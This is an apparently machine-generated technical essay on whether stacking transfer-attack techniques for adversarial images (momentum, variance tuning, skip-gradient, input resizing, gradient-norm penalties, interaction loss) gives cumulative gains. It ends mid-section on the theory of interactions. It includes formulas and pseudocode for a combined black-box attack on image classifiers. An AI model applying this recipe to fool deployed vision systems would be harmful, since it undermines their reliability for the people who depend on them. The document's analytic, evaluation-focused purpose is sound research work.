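# Whether combining transfer-attack techniques for adversarial examples gives cumulative gains across models

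## What transfer attacks are and what a cumulative gain would be

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a machine-learning model that classified the original correctly gets the altered version wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found that some images altered to fool one network also fooled others, including networks with a different design or different training data. How often this happened varied. On handwritten digits, examples built against a small two-layer network caused 100% error on that network and 6.6% on a wider version of it, while examples built against the wider one caused 20.3% error on the smaller.

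In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an alteration to an image, or perturbation, on a model they hold, called the source or surrogate model. They then use the altered image to try to fool a target model whose inner workings they cannot inspect. Transfer attacks are a practical security concern because they require no prior access to the target. They are also useful for testing defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends that anyone evaluating a defence try transfer attacks on it, partly because some defences only scramble the signals that a direct attack follows.

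Plain transfer attacks often fail, and researchers have spent years raising their success rate. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a hundred methods. Many of these are add-ons to the same basic procedure, so an attacker can combine several, and papers often report the combined result. Whether the separate gains add up is harder to establish than those results suggest, partly because "add up" can mean several things.

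Nearly every experiment gives the attacker a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon). No colour value of any pixel may move by more than ε, and most of this literature sets ε at 16/255, or 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale that digital images use for brightness. Inside that budget the attacker tries to raise the source model's loss, the error score that training had driven down. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did it in a single step:

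x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, J the loss, and ∇J the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel affects the loss. The attack moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255. I-FGSM is the usual "plain attack" to which researchers add their techniques.

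An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong label that the attacker chose, and Wang and colleagues allow it 300 steps where the untargeted attack gets ten. For N perturbed images and a target model f, the untargeted success rate is

success rate = 100 × (number of images i with f(x_adv,i) ≠ y_i) / N

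The measured transfer rate can depend on which images are counted. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, attacked one copy of the Inception v3 network with examples made on another copy. Among images that fooled the source copy, the one-step attack succeeded on 56% and the iterative attack on 46%, but counting all 1,000 images changed the rates to 52% and 51%, reducing the gap from ten points to one. Counting all images also credits the attack with images the target would have misclassified anyway, and these networks misclassify roughly a fifth of clean images. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, avoided that problem by choosing 1,000 images that all seven of their models classified correctly.

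### Why fooling the source is not enough

An iterative attack almost never fails on its own source model. Wang and colleagues ran I-FGSM on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the resulting images fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time. The same images fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, whose architecture is quite different, 7.5% of the time. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) lists this unevenness across architectures among the main shortcomings of transfer.

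Strangely, searching harder on the source model can make an attack transfer less well. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, a one-step attack from Inception v3 fooled that model on 72.3% of images and the related Inception v4 on 28.2%. Ten iterative steps raised the success rate on Inception v3 to 100.0% but lowered it on Inception v4 to 22.8%. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same pattern a year earlier and suggested, without testing the idea, that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of one network.

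Dong and colleagues compared poor transfer to overfitting, with the perturbation fitting the source model too closely, as a trained model can fit its training data. In their account, two networks trained on similar data draw similar boundaries between classes around a given image, but each also has small, irregular regions of error that the other lacks. An attack that greedily increases the source's loss tends to end in one of those regions, producing an image that fools the source for reasons specific to that model. Two observations support this account. Transfer fell steadily as they gave I-FGSM more steps, and success on Inception v4 rose to 48.8% when they added momentum, a running sum of past gradients that steadies the direction of each step. The account is plausible, but other explanations could also fit these results. Dong and colleagues note that steadier steps also produce a larger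 overall perturbation within the same per-pixel budget, which might itself improve transfer.

An unsecured target is a model trained in the ordinary way, with no added defence. A secured target is one that developers have trained on adversarial examples, or wrapped in something that cleans or checks the input, to make it resist attack. Results on one kind of target are a poor guide to results on the other. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples that fooled a standard digit classifier 89.4% of the time fooled an adversarially trained one only 19.6% of the time.

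### Three claims about a combination

For two techniques A and B, S(0) is the success rate of the plain attack, S(A) and S(B) are the success rates with only that technique added, and S(AB) is the success rate with both.

The least a paper can claim for the stack is that it beats the plain attack, S(AB) > S(0). This is nearly worthless as evidence about combining, because A might do all the work while B does nothing. A more demanding claim is that the stack beats its best component, so that S(AB) is higher than both S(A) and S(B). Only then is there a cumulative gain, since an attacker who already has the better technique gets something from adding the other. The most demanding claim is additivity:

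S(AB) − S(0) = [S(A) − S(0)] + [S(B) − S(0)]

Published papers do not always distinguish between these. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) says that its method "naturally complements" attacks that transform the input image, which could mean any of the three. Reported figures can also be ambiguous. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025), adding the new method, ResPA, to five older attacks raises their average success rates by 4.2% to 20.3%. Each figure compares a combination with the older attack alone. Showing a cumulative gain also requires the success rate of ResPA alone under the same conditions, because ResPA might do as well alone as in the combination. The gains of 10.6% to 33.7% on secured targets in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) have the same limitation, because they also measure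 improvement over the older method in each pair.

### Additive on which scale?

Whether gains are additive also depends on how one measures them. In an invented example, the plain attack succeeds on 20% of images, adding technique A raises this to 50%, and adding technique B instead raises it to 40%.

In percentage points, A is worth 30 and B is worth 20, so an additive stack would reach 70%.

Adding the gains in log-odds gives a different prediction. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. The plain attack has odds of 0.25. A multiplies them by 4 and B by 2.67, so the combined odds are 0.25 × 4 × 2.67 = 2.67, which is a success rate of 72.7%.

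One can also count the images that the target still classifies correctly after an attack. That share is 80% with the plain attack, 50% with technique A (0.625 of the plain attack's share), and 60% with technique B (0.75 of it). If the two techniques act independently, the fractions multiply, so the target still classifies 0.80 × 0.625 × 0.75 = 0.375 of the images correctly, and the combined attack succeeds on 62.5%.

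Suppose the combined attack succeeds 65% of the time. That is below the additive prediction in percentage points, further below it in log-odds, and above it in survival terms. The three results differ only because the scale changes, since the attack is the same in each. The table lists these predictions alongside those for a second invented case, in which the techniques start from a stronger position.

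| Scale | Prediction when plain = 20%, A = 50%, B = 40% | Prediction when plain = 50%, A = 85%, B = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 70.0% | 115% (impossible) |
| Log-odds | 72.7% | 95.8% |
| Multiplied survival | 62.5% | 94.0% |

The impossible entry shows the ceiling effect. In the second case, B alone adds 30 points, but once A has raised the success rate to 85%, only 15 points remain. B's gain in percentage points must therefore shrink by at least half, however well the two techniques complement each other. So when a paper finds diminishing returns among strong attacks on easy targets, the cause may simply be that success rates cannot exceed 100%.

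Log-odds have no upper limit, but they magnify small changes in success rates near 0%. A rise from 1% to 2% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to about 67%, although on a test set of 1,000 images the first is 10 extra successes and the second is about 170.

The survival scale has the most natural interpretation, but it rests on the most doubtful assumption. It treats A's and B's successes as independent among the images that the plain attack missed. Images differ too much in how easily they fool models for that to hold. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that about half of its source images (9,615) fooled at least one model after the addition of non-adversarial noise, while other images resisted deliberate perturbation. If A and B both succeed on the fragile images, their successes overlap and the multiplied figure is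 too optimistic.

In the first invented case, suppose the stack fooled every image that A or B fools separately and no others, and that A and B each fool everything the plain attack does. The stack would then fool 50% of images if A's and B's successes overlapped completely, 62.5% if they were independent beyond the plain attack's successes, and 70% if they shared only those successes. A real stack can do better than 70% or worse than 50%, because it computes a new perturbation instead of choosing the better of two old ones.

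The problem also arises in real results. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a momentum attack gains about 13 percentage points in success rate on both VGG-16 (from 57.9% to 71.0%) and the vision transformer (from 14.5% to 27.5%) when combined with DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image. The gain is larger on the transformer if measured in odds, which rise by a factor of 2.24 there and 1.78 on VGG-16. But DIM reduces the failure rate more on VGG-16, by 31% compared with 15% on the transformer.

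I see no general reason to prefer one scale, and choosing one means assuming something about how the techniques work together. Comparing a stack with its best component avoids this problem because all three scales rank success rates on any single target in the same order. A stack that beats both its components in percentage points therefore also beats them in log-odds and in survivors. This makes cumulative gain a more robust thing to look for than additivity, which means little without a stated scale.

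### Designs that isolate a component

The clean experiment for two techniques is a 2×2 design with four cells: neither technique, A alone, B alone, and both. Every cell uses the same images, budget, number of steps and target. These four cells are enough to check all three claims. With the invented rates of 20%, 50%, 40% and 65%, A adds 30 points alone and 25 on top of B, while B adds 20 alone and 15 on top of A. The interaction, S(AB) − S(A) − S(B) + S(0), is −5 points, which means that the combined gain is 5 points less than the sum of the separate gains on the percentage-point scale.

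These four success rates don't always give a precise estimate of the interaction between two techniques. With 1,000 images per cell, the estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points if the cells are treated as independent samples. Using the same images in every cell usually reduces that error, but a 5-point shortfall in one run would still be weak evidence that the techniques interfere with each other.

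Published comparisons often omit one of the results needed to test for a cumulative gain. Wang and colleagues exclude combinations across their categories of attack, and outside the gradient-based category they run most methods on top of momentum by default. For VGG-16, their tables give results for the plain attack (36.5%), momentum (57.9%) and momentum with DIM (71.0%), but not for DIM without momentum. These results show that DIM adds 13.1 points when momentum is already present, but not whether the pair beats DIM alone or whether momentum would still add 21.4 points if DIM had come first. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) also uses momentum in every method in its main comparison.

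The full design requires many more runs as stacks grow. The attack HybridIR combines four techniques, which have sixteen on-off combinations. The leave-one-component-out test can be used instead and takes only five runs for four techniques, one with the full stack and one with each technique removed in turn. Each drop in success measures what the removed technique contributes when all the others are present. The test does not measure that technique's effect on its own or show which of the others it depends on.

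The test can also mislead when techniques duplicate one another. Suppose the plain attack scores 20%, A and B each raise it to 50%, and together they reach 52%. Removing either one lowers the score by only 2 points, so both look dispensable, but removing both lowers it by 32. A small drop therefore shows only that a technique is redundant alongside the others in the combination, and it may still work well alone.

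A table that reports only the full combination of techniques doesn't show how much each one contributes. Adding a row for the plain attack shows the total gain, but not how that gain divides among the techniques. One technique could produce more than the total gain while another cancels part of it.

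## How the techniques work and where each enters the attack

Each technique changes some part of the I-FGSM step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, wrote that step as follows, where x_t is the image after t steps:

x_{t+1} = Clip( x_t + α · sign(∇J(x_t)) )

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, and α is the step size. Clip keeps every colour value within ε of its original and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by 1 level per step and used 20 steps for a budget of ε = 16. Later papers mostly set α = ε/T for T steps, so ten steps of 1.6 add up to the same budget.

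Suppose an image has three grey pixels with values 120, 200 and 250, and the gradient is (0.006, −0.001, 0.003). The signs are +, − and +, so the first step gives 121.6, 198.4 and 251.6, which clipping leaves unchanged. If the third pixel's gradient stayed positive, the pixel would reach 255 on the fourth step and clipping would hold it there, with 11 levels of its budget unused.

The second pixel moved as far as the first, although its gradient is six times smaller, because the sign function discards the gradient's size. A technique that works on the gradient can therefore change a given step only by reversing the direction in which some pixels move. If two techniques reverse the same pixels, the second technique adds nothing to that step, even if their formulas differ.

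### Momentum

Momentum (MI) replaces the current gradient with a running sum:

m_{t+1} = μ · m_t + ∇J(x_t) / ‖∇J(x_t)‖₁

x_{t+1} = Clip( x_t + α · sign(m_{t+1}) )

The L1 norm, ‖·‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The decay factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Setting μ = 0 gives I-FGSM, while the usual setting, μ = 1, weights the newest gradient and all earlier ones equally. The sum steadies the direction and can also carry the search past small local peaks in the source model's loss.

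Dong and colleagues normalise each gradient because they noticed that its scale varies from step to step. In the three-pixel image, suppose the second gradient is (0.50, 0.05, −0.45), whose absolute values sum to a hundred times those of the first. I-FGSM would raise the second pixel. With μ = 1, momentum adds the normalised first gradient, (0.6, −0.1, 0.3), and gets (1.10, −0.05, −0.15), so the second pixel keeps falling. Without normalisation, the sum would be (0.506, 0.049, −0.447), which has the same signs as the second gradient alone, so momentum would not change the update.

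### Variance reduction and variance tuning

Two techniques with confusingly similar names take gradients at noisy copies of the image. Variance reduction (VR) is the simpler. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, replaced the gradient at the current image with an average over m copies:

G_t = (1/m) · Σ ∇J(x_t + ξ_i)

x_{t+1} = Clip( x_t + α · sign(G_t) )

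Each ξ_i is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They used 20 copies and a σ of 15 levels.

They reasoned that a trained network's gradient fluctuates sharply from one point to the next, even where the network classifies well, and that these fluctuations are specific to the source model. Averaging should therefore cancel them and leave the part that other models share. On 5,000 images, the source's averaged gradient was closer in direction to the target's gradient than the plain one was, and the agreement grew as they added copies. For one image, they also split ResNet-34's gradient into the averaged direction and the remainder at right angles to it. A small move in either direction fooled ResNet-34, but only the averaged direction worked on DenseNet-121, where even a large move along the remainder left the label unchanged. A single image is weak evidence, but it clearly illustrates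 what the averaging is supposed to remove.

The noise level needs tuning because too little noise leaves the fluctuations in place and too much biases the gradient. Wu and colleagues found that the best level was about 15 for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161.

Variance tuning (VMI, when combined with momentum) uses the noisy copies to compute a correction. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, defined the "gradient variance" of an image as

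V(x) = (1/N) · Σ ∇J(x + r_i) − ∇J(x)

The noise r_i is uniform between −βε and βε. With their settings, N = 20 and β = 1.5, that is 24 levels either way. Despite its name, V isn't a statistical variance. It is the average gradient in the neighbourhood minus the gradient at the point itself. VMI adds the value from the previous step to the current gradient before accumulating momentum:

m_{t+1} = μ · m_t + (∇J(x_t) + V(x_{t−1})) / ‖∇J(x_t) + V(x_{t−1})‖₁

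At the first step there is no previous value, so V is zero and the step is identical to MI's.

VMI uses the value of V from the previous step, an idea Wang and He took from methods that speed up network training by correcting each noisy gradient with information from the wider training set. There is also an algebraic reason to use the previous value. With the current step's value, the sum would be ∇J(x_t) + V(x_t), so the point gradient would cancel and only the neighbourhood average would remain. That average is VR with uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise. Wang and colleagues print VMI with the current step's value in their 2026 benchmark, and their formula, read literally, describes VR plus momentum.

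The two techniques can move the same pixel in opposite directions in a single step. Suppose a pixel's gradient was 5 at the previous image and its neighbourhood average was 2, giving a correction of −3. At the current image, the gradient is 2 and the neighbourhood average is 1. VR uses the current average, which is positive, so it raises the pixel. Variance tuning adds the previous correction to the current gradient, giving 2 − 3 = −1, so it lowers the pixel if we ignore momentum.

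Once momentum is present, much of this difference disappears. Write M(x) for the neighbourhood average at x, set μ = 1, and ignore the normalisation. Adding up VMI's corrected gradients from the start to step t, the plain gradients cancel in pairs and leave

M(x_0) + M(x_1) + … + M(x_{t−1}) + ∇J(x_t)

VR with momentum gives the same sum, except that the last term is M(x_t). Normalisation prevents exact cancellation, so real runs will differ by more than one term. The two attacks are still closely related, and their default neighbourhoods are nearly the same size. Uniform noise of up to 24 levels in either direction has a standard deviation of 13.9, compared with 15 for VR.

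### The skip gradient method

The skip gradient method (SGM) changes how the attack computes a gradient inside the source model. It applies to networks such as ResNets, which consist of residual blocks. Each block passes its input z_i straight through a skip connection and adds the output of a residual branch f_i:

z_{i+1} = z_i + f_i(z_i)

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients layer by layer from the output back to the image, multiplies by 1 + f_i′(z_i) at each block. The 1 comes from the skip connection and f_i′ from the branch. SGM replaces that factor with

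1 + γ · f_i′(z_i)

where γ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. Setting γ = 1 restores the ordinary gradient. A route through the network that passes through k residual branches is multiplied by γ k times, so the routes with the most branches fade fastest.

Scaling the branch derivatives by γ can reverse the direction in which the attack moves a pixel. Suppose a network has two residual blocks, each acting on a single number, with branch derivatives of −1.5 and 0.5. The ordinary gradient factor is (1 − 1.5) × (1 + 0.5) = −0.75. With γ = 0.5, it becomes (1 − 0.75) × (1 + 0.25) ≈ 0.31, which has the opposite sign.

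SGM does not change the forward pass, so the source model's predictions stay the same. But the vector it produces is no longer the gradient of the loss, and the case for using it is empirical. *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) introduced the method after finding that skip connections make it easy to generate highly transferable examples. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) keeps the same single decay factor. Both papers present SGM as compatible with any gradient-based attack, provided the source model has skip connections.

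### Random resizing and translation kernels

Random resizing (DI, also called DIM when combined with momentum) changes the image that enters the source model. At each step, with probability p, the attack resizes the image at random and pads it to a fixed size at a random position. It then computes

∇J( D(x_t) )

where D is the random transformation. Backpropagation carries the gradient back through D to the original pixels. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced the technique. At p = 0 it reduces to I-FGSM, and Wang and He use p = 0.5. The aim is a perturbation that does not depend on the exact size and position at which the source model sees the image.

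DI uses one random view per step, so by itself it makes the direction less steady. Momentum adds up the directions from successive steps, so in this pair it may partly be averaging out randomness that DI introduced. DI's effect also depends on the source model's training. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that DI can reduce transfer when the source model is itself robust to adversarial examples, and that the resizing causes most of the harm.

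The translation-invariant attack (TI) began with a similar idea, which was to find a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every shift would be expensive. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) assumes that the source model's gradient is nearly the same at an image and at a slightly shifted copy. Under that assumption, averaging over the shifts is the same as blurring a single gradient:

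x_{t+1} = Clip( x_t + α · sign(W ∗ ∇J(x_t)) )

Here W is a fixed grid of weights, called a kernel, and ∗ is convolution, which replaces each entry with a weighted average of the entries around it. Wang and He use a 7×7 Gaussian kernel, which takes the place of 49 shifted copies and requires computing only one gradient.

On the three-pixel image, TI with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ blurs the first gradient, (0.006, −0.001, 0.003), so the second pixel's value becomes 0.0015 − 0.0005 + 0.00075 = 0.00175. The attack therefore raises the second pixel along with its neighbours instead of lowering it. TI smooths across the pixels of one gradient, whereas VR smooths each pixel's gradient across several versions of the whole image.

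### Regularisation terms and the gradient-norm penalty

A regularisation term changes what the attack tries to maximise. The attack now maximises

J(x_adv) − λ · R(x_adv)

where R is a penalty and λ ≥ 0 is its weight. The designer chooses an R that is large for perturbations expected to transfer badly. The interaction loss in HybridIR, for instance, penalises cooperation between parts of the perturbation. Some attacks add a reward, which is the same construction with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues describe one, TAP, that rewards the distance between the clean and altered images in the source model's internal features.

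With the penalty R, each step follows ∇J − λ∇R. The penalty changes the step at a given pixel only if λ∇R has the same sign as ∇J and a larger magnitude. A small λ may therefore affect the step at very few pixels, while a large one can reduce the attack's success on the source model.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, penalised steepness. If an adversarial image sits on a narrow peak of the source's loss, a slightly different target model may have no peak at that spot. On a broad plateau the image has more room for such differences. Their attack, PGN (penalising gradient norm), starts from

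J(x_adv) − λ · max ‖∇J(x′)‖₂

where the maximum runs over all images x′ within ζ of x_adv, and ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. Finding that maximum at each step is impractical. PGN draws a random x′ from the neighbourhood and uses it in both terms, J(x′) − λ‖∇J(x′)‖₂.

The gradient of this expression contains second derivatives. Let u be the gradient at x′ scaled to length 1, and let H be the Hessian, the table of how each entry of the gradient responds to a change in each pixel. The direction to follow is

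∇J(x′) − λ · H · u

For a colour image of 299×299 pixels, H has about 72 billion entries. But the attack needs only H · u, which is the rate at which the gradient changes along one direction. PGN estimates it by computing a second gradient a short distance α back along u and taking the difference:

H · u ≈ [ ∇J(x′) − ∇J(x′ − αu) ] / α

Substituting this into the line above, and writing δ for λ/α, gives

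(1 − δ) · ∇J(x′) + δ · ∇J(x′ − αu)

The penalty has become a weighted average of two ordinary gradients. To check the arithmetic in one dimension, suppose the slope at x′ is 10 and grows by 3 per unit, with α = 1.6 and δ = 0.5, so that λ = 0.8. The exact formula gives 10 − 0.8 × 3 = 7.6. At a distance α back from x′, the slope is 10 − 1.6 × 3 = 5.2, and the average of 10 and 5.2 is also 7.6. The two results match exactly only because this slope changes at a constant rate.

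The approximation works fairly well on real networks. Ge and colleagues added the penalty to I-FGSM and attacked 1,000 images. Computing the second derivatives directly took 470 seconds and 7,887 MiB of memory. The two-gradient version took 96 seconds and 1,631 MiB, and its success rate was one to two percentage points lower. Plain I-FGSM took 52 seconds. The perturbations from the exact and approximate versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical directions.

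At each step, the full PGN attack draws 20 random points from a neighbourhood of 48 levels either way, computes the two-gradient average at each point, averages the 20 results and feeds that average into the momentum update. The paper is inconsistent about how far back the second gradient is taken. The derivation scales the backward step by the L2 norm, while the printed algorithm uses the L1 norm, which gives a shorter step in the same direction. The difference could matter because Ge and colleagues report that much smaller steps weaken the attack, as the two gradients are then nearly the same.

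### One attack with everything in it

The pseudocode below combines MI, VR, SGM, DI, TI and a regularisation term.

```
input: image x, label y, source model f
settings: budget ε, steps T, samples N, noise level σ,
          resize probability p, penalty weight λ,
          branch decay γ, kernel W, momentum decay μ

α = ε / T
x_adv = x
m = 0

repeat T times:
    total = 0
    repeat N times:
        z = x_adv + Gaussian noise of size σ         (VR)
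        with probability p: z = resize_and_pad(z)    (DI)
        L = J(f(z), y) − λ · R(z)                    (regularisation)
        g = backpropagate L to x_adv,
            scaling residual branches by γ           (SGM)
        total = total + g
    g = total / N
    g = W ∗ g                                        (TI)
    m = μ · m + g / ‖g‖₁                             (MI)
    x_adv = Clip(x_adv + α · sign(m))

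return x_adv
```

Each technique has its own line and can be turned off separately. Turning them all off leaves I-FGSM, while turning off only DI and TI and using the interaction loss as R gives the outline of HybridIR.

| Slot in the step | Techniques | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attack takes its gradients | VR, VMI, PGN | Neighbourhood of size zero (and δ = 0 for PGN) |
| Image fed to the source model | DI | p = 0 |
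| Quantity to maximise | Interaction loss and other regularisation terms | λ = 0 |
| Backward pass through the model | SGM | γ = 1 |
| Smoothing across pixels | TI | Kernel with a single weight of 1 |
| Accumulation across steps | MI | μ = 0 |

Techniques in different rows can be combined without rewriting any of them, but the designer still has to choose how to combine them. The pseudocode draws a new random resize for every noisy copy, so with N = 20 each step averages about twenty views. Drawing one resize per step would be an equally reasonable reading of "VR plus DI", but it would produce a different attack.

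VR, VMI and PGN are alternatives for the first row. An attacker could nest them, but this often just adds more averaging over noise. Averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15 levels and then over uniform noise of up to 24 levels in either direction is equivalent to averaging once over noise with a standard deviation of about 20 levels. When Ge and colleagues combined PGN with VMI and other gradient-based attacks, they avoided nesting by dropping PGN's random sampling and keeping only its two-gradient average. The "PGN" in those combinations is therefore a reduced version of the attack they report elsewhere under the same name.

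Regularisation terms share a row of the table but can be combined, since an attack can subtract two penalties as easily as one. Using two means tuning two weights, and the penalties may push the same pixel in opposite directions.

Some combinations run even though the original derivation no longer applies. PGN's formula approximates a penalty on the loss only if its two inputs are true gradients of that loss, and SGM supplies skewed gradients. Ge and colleagues combined the two and the attack runs, but it is no longer clear what it maximises.

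### Different slots, overlapping effects

The slots describe where a technique sits in the code, which can depend partly on how the technique is presented. PGN was formulated as a regularisation term, but the finite-difference approximation reduces the penalty to a rule for choosing points and averaging their gradients, so the table puts it beside VR. TI was formulated as a transformation of the input but is implemented as a blur applied to the gradient. Wang and colleagues place it with the input transformations, next to DI, in their six categories.

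When δ = 0, or when the backward step is so short that the two gradients coincide, PGN averages the gradient over 20 random nearby points and accumulates momentum. This is the same as VR with momentum, except that the noise is wider and uniform. Ge and colleagues describe the short-step limit as MI, but their algorithm still samples random points in that limit, which MI does not do.

A technique can also resemble VR from a different row. For small noise, the average loss over noisy copies of an image is approximately

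J(x) + (σ²/2) · tr H(x)

The trace, tr H, adds up the curvature of the loss along each pixel's direction. Near a peak it is negative, and the sharper the peak, the more negative it is. VR therefore behaves roughly as if it penalized sharp peaks with a weight of σ²/2, although its formula contains no penalty. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) adds an explicit penalty on the same quantity to the objective. An attacker who combined this penalty with VR, which acts through the choice of points, could largely be applying the same correction twice. The approximation holds for small noise, and 15 levels isn't especially small, so the actual overlap has to be measured.

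Another attack, RAP (reverse adversarial perturbation), looks for flat regions by searching for the nearby point where the loss is lowest and then trying to raise the loss there. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) treats RAP and PGN as two ways to reach the same goal. RAP searches for its nearby point and PGN picks one at random, but both then use a gradient from somewhere other than the current image.

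Even momentum resembles this group, because it combines gradients from several images near the original. Its running sum includes gradients from the images the attack has already passed through, all within the same budget of 16 levels around the original. Wang and He note that momentum uses only points along the attack's path, while variance tuning samples the space around it. Of the techniques in the table, SGM has the least obvious connection to averaging, because it changes how the source model computes each gradient.

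### Counting gradient computations

Stacked attacks can also differ greatly in how much computation they need, which is usually measured by the number of gradients computed. Each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the source model. With ten steps, I-FGSM computes 10 gradients per image. Adding MI doesn't increase that number, because its running sum reuses gradients the attack has already computed. Adding SGM, DI or TI doesn't increase it either.

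VMI computes one gradient at the current image and 20 in its neighbourhood at every step, for a total of 210. The 20 from the final step go unused, so an implementation that skips them needs only 190. VR with 20 copies needs 200. PGN computes two gradients at each of 20 points per step, for a total of 400. Nesting one sampling method inside another multiplies the number of gradients. Wang and He also combine VMI with SIM, which averages gradients over five scaled copies of the image, and this combination needs 1,050 gradients at their settings.

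Comparing MI with VMI at ten steps therefore also means comparing 10 gradients with 210. The comparison can still be unfair when the totals match. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues gave both sides 100 gradients per image, with VR taking five steps of 20 copies and the plain attack taking 100 steps. But Dong and colleagues found that I-FGSM transfers less well as its steps increase, so the extra steps may have weakened the plain attack. In Wu and colleagues' comparison with momentum, every attack took five steps, so MI used 5 gradients per image and VR used 100.

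## Theory: whether the techniques share one mechanism

The overlaps in the previous section were found by comparing formulas. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) argued more broadly that several techniques with unrelated formulas all improve transfer by reducing cooperation between different parts of the perturbation. If so, an attack that already uses one of these techniques may have little cooperation left for a second to remove. Wang, Ren and colleagues were more hopeful about combining the techniques, and did so in HybridIR.

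### Measuring cooperation inside a perturbation

Their measure comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are perturbation units, which can be single pixel values or larger patches of the image. For any set S of units, v(S) is the attack's score when the attacker applies only those units and leaves the rest of the image clean:

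v(S) = highest score for a wrong class − score for the right class

The scores are the network's raw outputs, before it converts them into probabilities. When v(S) is positive, the source model misclassifies the image.

A unit's Shapley value is what it adds to v on average, over every order in which the units could join:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out unit i, and n is the number of units. The interaction between units i and j is the change in i's Shapley value when j is always present instead of always absent:

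I_ij = φ(i, with j present) − φ(i, with j absent)

Suppose a perturbation has two units. The clean image scores −4, unit 1 alone raises the score to −3, unit 2 alone raises it to −2.5, and both together raise it to 1. Unit 1 adds 1 point without unit 2 and 3.5 points with it, so the interaction is 2.5. The formula v(both) − v(1) − v(2) + v(neither) gives the same number, since 1 + 3 + 2.5 − 4 = 2.5. The Shapley values of units 1 and 2 are 2.25 and 2.75, which add up to the full rise of 5.

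This interaction is calculated the same way as the interaction between two techniques in a 2×2 design, but it is between parts of a single perturbation. A low value therefore doesn't show whether the techniques that produced the perturbation combine well.

Positive interactions may make the attack fragile. Several units may form a pattern, such as an edge, that works only when all of them are present. If a target model responds to unit 1 in the example but not unit 2, its score would rise by 1 instead of 5.

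Computing one interaction exactly means scoring every subset of the other units. The average over all pairs is much cheaper:

average I = 1/(n − 1) · average over i of [ v(all) − v(all except i) − v(i) + v(none) ]

The bracket compares what unit i adds when it joins last with what it adds when it joins first. The interaction loss (IR) subtracts λ times this average from the attack's ordinary loss.

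Even the faster formula is too slow to apply to single pixels, so Wang, Ren and colleagues divide the image into a 16×16 grid and use its 256 cells as the units. At each step they draw 32 random sets of 32 cells and average v(all) − v(all except the set) − v(set) + v(none) over the draws. Each draw requires two extra gradients, so the attack computes about 65 gradients per step. Over the 100 steps they ran, that is about 6,500 gradients, compared with 100 for the plain attack.

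The estimate also changes how much weight a given λ puts on the interaction. If the score is roughly quadratic in the perturbation, each draw sums the interactions of 32 × 224 = 7,168 pairs, each with one cell inside the set and one outside. Wang, Ren and colleagues also leave out the factor 1/(n − 1). Their λ = 1 for ResNets therefore puts about 7,000 times as much weight on the average interaction as the same λ would in the original objective.

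### What the 2020 propositions establish

The proofs approximate the source model's loss by its slope and curvature at the clean image and drop the higher terms. With g for the gradient and H for the Hessian, the interaction between pixels a and b is then about

I_ab ≈ δ_a · H_ab · δ_b

where δ_a and δ_b are the changes to the two pixels. Two of the three propositions show up in a small example. Take two pixels with g = (2, 1), an H whose only non-zero entry is H_12 = H_21 = 0.1, and two steps of size 1, without the sign function or clipping.

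A single step of double size changes the pixels by (4, 2), so the interaction is 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.80. The two-step attack recomputes the gradient after its first step and gets (2.1, 1.2), so the total change is (4.1, 2.2) and the interaction is 0.90. This illustrates the first proposition, that multi-step attacks produce larger interactions than single-step ones. With momentum, the second step uses the average of the two gradients, so the total change is (4.05, 2.1) and the interaction is 0.85. This illustrates the third proposition, that momentum lowers the interactions of a multi-step attack.

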